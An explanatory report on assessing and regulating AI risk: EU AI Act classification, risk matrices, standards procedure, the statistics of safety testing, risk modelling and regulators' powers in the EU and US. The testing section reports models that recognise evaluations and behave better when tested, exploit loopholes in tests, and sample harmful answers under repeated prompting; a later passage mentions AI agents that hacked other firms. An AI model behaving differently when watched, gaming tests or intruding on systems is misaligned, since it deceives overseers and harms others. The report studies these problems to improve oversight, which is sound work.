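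More time may not settle every case. According to Hanif and colleagues, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined more than 100 systems used in companies and found the right class unclear for about 40%. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied the final Act with 78 practitioners at a company of more than 100,000 employees. The practitioners had trouble with the Act's legal definitions and scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped them considerably. In the first phase, 11 of them each classified a system of their own. Observers could see where people got stuck but could not compare their answers, because no two people classified the same system.

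The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may reduce the confusion. They aim to clarify the process with worked examples. They aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that national authorities are expected to follow them. The Commission could test whether the guidelines help by repeating the Delft experiment with and without them, on cases that aren't among the examples.

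Researchers could test prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, in a similar way. Two assessors would separately read the same provider's file and judge whether it contains objective acceptance criteria and whether those criteria are strict enough. They might well agree on whether the criteria exist, but are much less likely to agree on whether they are strict enough, because the draft lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

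### Does a worse risk get a worse score?

Assessors can agree completely and still rank risks in the wrong order. Many organisations score risks on a risk matrix, a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) criticises these grids, and a simple example shows the problem.

A framework might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. A risk with probability 0.55 and severity 0.55 is high, and its expected harm is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. A risk with probability 0.49 and severity 1.0 is only medium, although its expected harm is 0.49. A company that worked through its high risks first would start with the risk that has the lower expected harm.

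How often the grid reverses the order of two risks depends on how probability and severity are distributed. If they are independent and evenly spread, the grid ranks about 58% of random pairs correctly, ties 37.5% and reverses only about 5%. In Cox's more worrying case, severe harms are rare and common harms are mild, a familiar pattern in safety work. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk of 0.375 on both scales has an expected harm of 0.14 and counts as low. A risk with probability 0.05 and severity 0.70 has an expected harm of 0.035 and counts as medium. Under this assumption, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a company would do better to set its priorities at random than to use the grid.

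Defenders of matrices can fairly reply that these examples assume exact numbers, and someone who has exact numbers can multiply them and doesn't need a grid. People assessing AI risks often have only rough judgements, and their realistic alternative to a matrix may be an unstructured argument in a meeting. A matrix at least makes them consider probability and severity separately and leaves a record that others can dispute.

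A regulator may also reasonably care about more than expected harm, and prefer preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people to preventing 1,000 accidents that kill one each. That preference could justify the ranking in the second example, where the grid ranks the more severe risk higher, but it makes the first example look worse, because the less severe risk ranks higher there.

Better design also helps, and Cox proposed rules for designing risk matrices rather than banning them. For example, if each likelihood or severity band covers values ten times those of the band below, and the score is the sum of the two band numbers, the matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order only if they differ by less than a factor of ten. This error is tolerable for a danger like AI-assisted bioterrorism, where the estimates themselves may be off by more than that. Such a matrix is suitable for sorting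 a long list of risks into a rough order, but much less suitable for deciding whether a risk near an acceptance limit is tolerable. Before adopting a standard that relies on a matrix, the drafters could run a set of risks with known values through it and count the pairs ranked in the wrong order, which would take an afternoon.

### How a European standard is checked

The European Commission described the checks on AI standards in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then drafts them by consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and can explain the law, but they have no vote. To speed up the drafting, the bodies' technical board decided in September 2025 to postpone new projects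 unrelated to the request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

The Commission also assesses drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The text must fit EU law and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Any tests must be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This last criterion fits poorly with a standard on quality management, although the Act itself requires a quality management system. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

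A draft then goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. The committee works through the comments and revises the text. If members approve the revised text in a formal vote, CEN-CENELEC publishes it. The Commission assesses the final version and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the legal presumption of compliance. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after the standard is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

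EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the AI Act standards to complete this process. Its enquiry closed in January 2026, and the draft missed both approval thresholds, one for the number of countries in favour and one weighted by population. The draft drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the committee set aside five days in March to discuss the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The enquiry evidently had some effect, since a draft that too few countries supported had to change before it could pass.

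prEN 18228 is at an earlier stage. The committee finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. ISS (2026), the Serbian standards body, lists a 12-week ballot that began on 7 May 2026. National comment periods varied a good deal. Finland's ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS (2026), its standards body, while Germany's, on a bilingual version of CEN-CENELEC's draft, ran from 11 September to 11 November.

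This procedure tests traceability quite well. EN 18286 has an annex that links its clauses to articles of the Act, so an official can check for duties that no clause covers. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute because of basic differences in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. Ziosi and colleagues explain in their survey of open problems that general risk management standards such as ISO 31000 define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include opportunities. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people, so a company could manage risk very well under the first definition while its customers were harmed.

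The procedure also tests for consensus, but people disagree about whose consensus it is. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission answered with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and the sample might not be representative, according to the newsletter that reported it. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the experts' affiliations are not public.

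Secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to test a draft. Working documents are confidential, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The public can read the draft at the enquiry stage, but in Germany a copy of prEN 18228 costs at least €173.40. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before approval. But she urged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparency.

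The Commission's review is weakest at establishing whether a standard reduces risk. The Commission says it will assess whether a standard guarantees the level of protection that the law requires, but its description of the procedure includes no trial on real systems. Officials judge from the text whether a test is reproducible. Nobody has to show that two teams who ran the test got the same result, or that companies that follow the draft cause less harm than companies that don't.

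The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), illustrates the gap. It explains quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The provider of the health-advice assistant could plan to review 1,000 conversations a month, review all 1,000 and count that as effective, even if the sample missed every conversation in which someone came to harm. The draft's clauses on monitoring after release and on serious incidents may bring such failures to light later.

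### What comparisons and pilots add

One inexpensive way to test a framework's coverage is to compare it with another. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and the medical-device standard ISO 14971. Each group had gaps that the other filled.

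The companies' frameworks often left out what they meant by risk, why they had chosen their thresholds, and how a test result translated into the severity and likelihood of harm. Most also were ambiguous about or didn't address whether risk management would get sufficient resources, which the standards stress. The standards were abstract and weren't written with the most capable models in mind. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, which some company frameworks do, and risk management standards rarely provide for stress-testing by outsiders. Standards bodies also revise their documents slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the electrical standards body IEC reviews its standards at intervals of three to 12 years.

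A comparison like this can't reveal a harm that both sides have overlooked. The standards have been used for decades in high-stakes industries, on products such as medical devices and aircraft, but that record is only indirect evidence that the same methods will work for a general-purpose model.

Pilots can test whether a standard is feasible. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Spain started early with a pilot that admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and later published practical guides for other providers. A sandbox can reveal that a clause is unintelligible, or that a small company needs six months to produce a document that a large one already has. It is a poor test of whether the rules reduce harm, because the participants are volunteers who get unusual amounts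 of help from the regulator, and there is usually no comparison group.

In the United States, NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework through public drafts and workshops, which also tested mostly wording and consensus. When NIST released the framework in 2023, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. Its ARIA programme, launched in 2024, does part of that work. ARIA evaluates AI applications by testing the model, having people attack it, and observing ordinary users. The pilot used low-stakes tasks such as planning meals or discussing a television series without spoiling it. Testing with users can catch problems that testing the model alone would miss, but ARIA measures how applications behave and doesn't compare organisations that follow NIST's framework with those that don't.

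A randomised trial could compare teams that follow a draft standard with teams that don't. Researchers would give many development teams the same task, such as building a triage assistant, and randomly assign half of them to follow the draft while the rest worked as usual. Testers who didn't know which teams had followed the draft would then look for serious faults. If 40% of the ordinary teams' systems had a serious fault and the standard halved that share, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size would be expensive and far larger than Spain's pilot, which had 12 systems. It would also provide little evidence about catastrophes too rare to appear in any trial. But for common faults in ordinary high-risk systems, the trial may cost little compared with having thousands of companies follow a standard that doesn't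 work.

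## How far can the tests behind a risk assessment be trusted?

Most of the criteria described so far assume that test results are accurate. A company compares a score with a threshold to decide what to do next. If the score is misleading, the company can follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous system.

Developers run three main kinds of test before release. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a practice computer network. Propensity tests measure how often it misbehaves, for example by misleading users, when nobody is pushing it to. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when people try to get past them. In many safeguard tests the testers play the attackers, a practice called red-teaming.

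### From a score to a claim about harm

Cybench, a widely used test of hacking ability, consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a small program or website to find a hidden piece of text. If a new model solves one of the hardest exercises and a company concludes that criminals would do more damage with the model, the company is making several inferences.

Predicting harm from a test score relies on several assumptions. The score has to reflect what the model can do, not just how the testers set it up. The exercises have to resemble real attacks, which involve messier networks and defenders who respond. Criminals have to get past the model's safeguards and know how to use its help. That help then has to lead to more damage, which may not happen if defenders use the same model to fix the flaws first. A poor set-up makes the model look less dangerous than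 it is, while unrealistically tidy exercises can make it look more dangerous.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be.

Assessors of the health-advice assistant test it on cases written by doctors. They use the results to infer how it will respond to the messages real people type, then whether people will follow its advice and whether the advice will injure them. The experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that even the first inference can fail.

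### What a clean result shows

Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can easily pass 3,000 times in a row. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

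The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the company can claim only that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000. In a million daily conversations, that would still allow up to 1,000 failures.

The health-advice company would need about 30 million clean tests to support its limit of one serious harm per 10 million conversations. At one minute per answer, a doctor would need 500,000 hours to grade them, or more than 200 working years. An automatic grader would be much faster, but one that missed half of the dangerous answers would double the upper bound on the harm rate.

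Even a product that is safer than the limit requires would probably fail this test. An assistant that caused one harm per 20 million conversations, half the allowed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million tests without a failure. After one failure, the company would need about 47 million tests in total to make the same claim.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to eight public test suites. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 174. A model that answered one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59% chance of a clean result. But a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts, so a clean result is strong evidence against failures that common. For failures too rare for any affordable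 benchmark to detect, Kaur, who works at a security firm, thinks developers should stop enlarging the benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

### When the bound doesn't hold

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Prompts are often not independent, because test writers produce many of them from one template. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The company has the equivalent of about 880 independent tests, so it can claim only roughly "under 1 in 290" instead of "under 1 in 1,000". Kaur notes that the correction is only approximate, but clustering always makes a result with no failures less informative.

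Unrepresentative prompts are a worse problem because adding more of them doesn't help. Suppose 1% of users describe their symptoms in a mix of two languages, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 in 100 of those conversations. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000. If no test case mixes languages, the tests can't reveal these failures, however many are run.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Tests that imitate attackers can be expected to differ from ordinary use, and the prompts may be much closer to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

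Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even if test questions came from the same population as real ones, tests could still miss failures because users ask so many more questions than testers do.

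The bound holds even less well for attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. They reuse what works, and once one attacker shares a successful method, others can use it every time. Kaur therefore argues that when an expert sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, they count as one trial.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a red team would break through the safeguards of 90% of inadequately protected models and 10% of adequately protected ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that its protection is inadequate fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). But if the team would also break through the safeguards of 85% of adequately protected models, the odds fall only to two-thirds of what they were (0.1/0.15). To interpret a failed attack, a checker therefore needs to know how the same team does against models of known quality.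 According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities.

### Scores that mislead

A company can run many tests and still get a misleading score, often because of weak elicitation, which means that the testers didn't get the model to do its best. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two evaluations from 2024 that used Cybench, a benchmark that rates each exercise by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Cybench's creators tested eight models, and none could solve, without guidance, an exercise that had taken people more than 11 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models, including some of the same ones, with its own software around them. All five reliably solved at least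 11 of the 14 exercises that had taken people up to 32 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the teams differed in more than their software, and the models are long out of date. But someone who had read only the first evaluation would have badly underestimated what those models could do.

Scores also mislead when a model has seen the questions in training. Suppose a health assistant is tested on 1,000 cases, 600 of which appeared in its training data. If it mishandles 1% of the familiar cases and 6% of the new ones, its measured error rate is 3%, half the rate that new patients would face. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same problem makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the side of caution.

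Knowing how a test works can also help a model, even if it has not seen the questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer on such tests, and their written reasoning showed no sign that the models had recognised the tests. Keeping test questions secret would not fully prevent this, because descriptions of common test designs are public.

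Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more tests will only make them more confident in that wrong figure.

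It is much less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites two 2026 studies with different results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when models mentioned a test in their reasoning, this had little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse requests more often. Developers typically report how often a model mentions a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that these rates may be unreliable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few mentions and treated them as a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. A low rate in a safety report is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the tests.

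Finally, a test stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near the top. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models, asking each question once and then 10,000 times. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
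| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged on single answers, the last four models all look about 99% safe, but repeated sampling shows large differences between them. An automatic judge graded the answers, so these results call for some caution. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have drawn a harmful answer at least once. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its answers.

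Sampling every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues found a method that took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It draws answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weights each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it. The method requires access to the model's internals, and testers still have to think of the right questions.

### From test scores to risk estimates

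A quantitative risk model spells out each inference between a test score and a harm and puts a number on it. The modeller starts with a scenario, such as criminal groups that encrypt small businesses' files and demand a ransom. In a simple version with invented numbers, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. In each attempt, the group has to get into the network (50% chance), spread through it (40%) and encrypt the files (25%), so 5% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million a year.

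The modeller then asks experts how each number would change if the groups had an AI model with a given test score. Because the six numbers are multiplied together, the expected damage would triple if AI raised each one by a fifth (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

The experts also give a range for each number, and a computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total. Its width depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the six estimates is typically off by a factor of two. Independent errors partly cancel out, leaving the total typically off by a factor of five or six, but if all six estimates are too low by a factor of two, the total is 64 times too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independence, even though AI's abilities at different steps of an attack tend to improve together.

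The health-advice company could use a risk model to reduce the number of tests it needs. If it had good evidence that only one in 100 dangerous answers leads to serious harm, it could aim for dangerous answers in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. That would take 300,000 clean tests instead of 30 million. But the safety claim would then depend on the one-in-100 figure, which the company can't get by testing the AI model alone.

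*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed published attempts to link test scores to risk. It comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' frameworks. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and links the numbers in each model to scores on Cybench and BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates alone, discussed them, and then estimated again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

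The AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The reductions seem to be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by a factor of ten or more. Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

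Human experts can disagree widely among themselves too, as the earlier pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed. Working in two groups, experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating and deploying malware against a large company, given a 25% chance without AI. For an AI model that could solve the hardest exercise in the study, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 70% to 75%, while two in the other group said 38%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the task.

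The groups disagreed mainly about whether capture-the-flag exercises are informative about real malware development, so running Cybench again would not have reduced the disagreement. The agreement within each group is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its members had discussed their answers. For much the same reason, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies simulated expert panels, recommends using the spread of first-round estimates as a signal of uncertainty.

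Consulting more experts would not necessarily make the estimates more reliable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found greater disagreement about risks such as misalignment, which have no historical frequency to start from. Modellers also cannot easily check their estimates against events, because the catastrophes they are estimating have not happened.

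Jackson and colleagues suggest that many risk models may give a lower bound on the true risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. This isn't obviously true of SaferAI's estimates, which leave out entirely new kinds of attack but also assume that attackers can get past all safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Those assumptions push the estimates up. Like a risk matrix, a risk model of this kind is better suited to ranking than to deciding whether a risk is below an acceptance limit. Two models can give different estimates of the total damage while showing that the same safeguard would prevent most of it.

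Still, a risk model, like a stated risk tolerance, gives outsiders something specific to dispute. The pilot at least located the disagreement.

### What independent replication can repair

Independent testers can catch some of these problems by repeating a company's tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that this can reveal coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on small changes in the prompt. Reviewing the method can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. But reviewers who only read the method will miss errors that appear when someone runs the test, so the two kinds of check work best together.

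Running the same 3,000 prompts again mostly shows how much the answers vary between runs, so the two runs don't count as 6,000 independent trials. If the testers instead drew 3,000 new prompts from real use, and those also produced no failures, the combined result would support the claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 2,000.

The two Cybench evaluations show why an exact repeat may not be the most useful check. If the UK institute had rerun the creators' test with the same software, it would probably have found the same 11-minute ceiling, so it learned more by using its own software. But both teams used exercises from the same benchmark, so their results can't show whether those exercises resemble real attacks.

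Researchers can measure how much AI helps people with a realistic task by running an uplift study, in which some people attempt the task with AI and others without it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues recommend these studies because they leave less for experts to guess. But they are expensive, and researchers can't realistically run one on espionage by states or on models that don't exist yet.

In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says tests by the US and UK government institutes led to concrete improvements to its systems. It also wants outside assessments to disclose which system the testers used, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results.

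Developers' own reports often leave out how many tests were run and how many failed. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both exact numbers. Without them, an outsider can't calculate even the simple bound on the failure rate when no failures were found.

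## What powers, access and independence does a regulator need?

A regulator needs the legal power to order a company to hand over test results that its public reports leave out. It may then find that the company tested the wrong thing, or an earlier version of the model, so it also needs to be able to run its own tests. The people running them must be able to tell a good test from a bad one, and their income must not depend on the company.

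Hardly any government has all of this. The European Commission has broad powers over general-purpose models but little experience of using them. The UK has a skilled testing body that can't compel anyone to cooperate. In the United States, most outside checking still depends on the companies' consent.

### The EU procedure

National authorities will carry out most investigations under the AI Act, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If the health-advice assistant counted as high-risk, a national authority could demand the provider's documentation and training data. Under Article 74, it could see the source code only if other ways of checking had proved insufficient.

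The European Commission has more freedom with the general-purpose model the assistant is built on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, fills in the details of a procedure that can have six steps.

1. *Information request.* Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can ask the developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else they need to assess compliance. They must give a purpose and a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
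2. *Structured dialogue.* The AI Office can hold talks with the developer before it asks for information, for access to the model or for a remedy. These talks are optional.
3. *Evaluation.* The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself on either of two grounds. The information it gathered may be insufficient to assess compliance, or it may be investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
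4. *Remedies.* If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under *Article 93*. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during the talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
5. *Preliminary findings.* Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer what it has found. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file.
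6. *Fine.* *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

The Commission doesn't have to take every step. For example, it doesn't have to test a model before fining the developer for refusing access. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover would be €600 million, so refusing access to hide a bad result could be expensive.

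In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law. This power matters because the ordinary procedure could take far longer than a model's commercial life. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. It gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

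### Access up to staff level

Article 92 mentions access through "APIs", the interfaces through which customers' software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means". A developer could have read that narrowly, but the implementing regulation makes such a reading much harder to justify, because the Commission may request all the access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation lists source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

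A tester with only customer-level access couldn't confirm that the version under test was the one on sale, or switch off a filter to see what the model would do without it. They also couldn't use Angell and colleagues' more efficient method of estimating rare failures, because it requires access to the model's internals.

The Commission may require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the Commission's prompts as they arrived and block those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The next evaluation's results would then look better than they should.

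Developers reasonably object that unlogged access to a model's weights is a security risk, and that a stolen copy of a leading model could be more dangerous than anything the evaluation might find. To address this, the regulation requires outside experts to commit to confidentiality and security protocols throughout their appointment, and the Commission must assess those protocols before appointing them. These safeguards may be adequate for ordinary trade secrets, but for weights, testing on the developer's premises would probably be safer than copying them to Brussels.

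When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider any contracts they have had with the developer under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict 12-month bar would be hard to apply because many people who know how to test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

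The Code of Practice provides for evaluators whom developers hire themselves, but in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking for advice on what independence and qualifications to require of them, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

The first test of these powers may come soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open investigations as early as December into both companies, whose AI agents had hacked other firms. The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies, because lawyers dispute its scope, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines suggest broader coverage, since they treat a model's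 life as beginning with its main training run. If the narrower reading is upheld, the Commission could examine a released model, including its weights, but would have no authority over a more capable one that the company uses only in-house.

### The United States: consent, and a bill

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord describes four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists as internal controls on the model, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump has called it morally binding.

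The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026, a month before their deadline for minimum internal standards, so an auditor could in theory spend its first month with no standard to audit against. The companies also agreed to announce a timeline for technical safety controls by the end of December, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, as Stan reports. None of the deadlines covers finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all before its auditor reaches a conclusion.

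Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications an assessor needs or what independence requires, and has no rule for conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or by hiring one with no previous ties to the company and letting it work without restrictions. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance services, and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide them, but the omissions are easy to confirm.

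The task force behind the accord, called the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It may also let the industry set up its own safety and security standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

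MyJoyOnline reports that CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, is to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). The government kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what happens after a bad result.

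The states have more legal power but less access to models. California can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own published framework, but SB 53 gives the state no dedicated power to test a model. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and Illinois requires a yearly audit. States will therefore mostly rely on reports by developers or their auditors to judge whether a model is dangerous.

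### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representative Obernolte put forward in July, would create two kinds of outside check, which correspond roughly to verification and validation.

The first is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has complied with its own framework. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

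The second check is of the framework's quality. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would judge whether the company's safeguards, governance and monitoring keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The check would cover models that the company uses only internally, which avoids the dispute over the scope of the EU's Act.

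To get a licence, the verifier would submit its tests, metrics and methods to the department and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would then report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. If the verifier concluded that a finding was no longer valid, it would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

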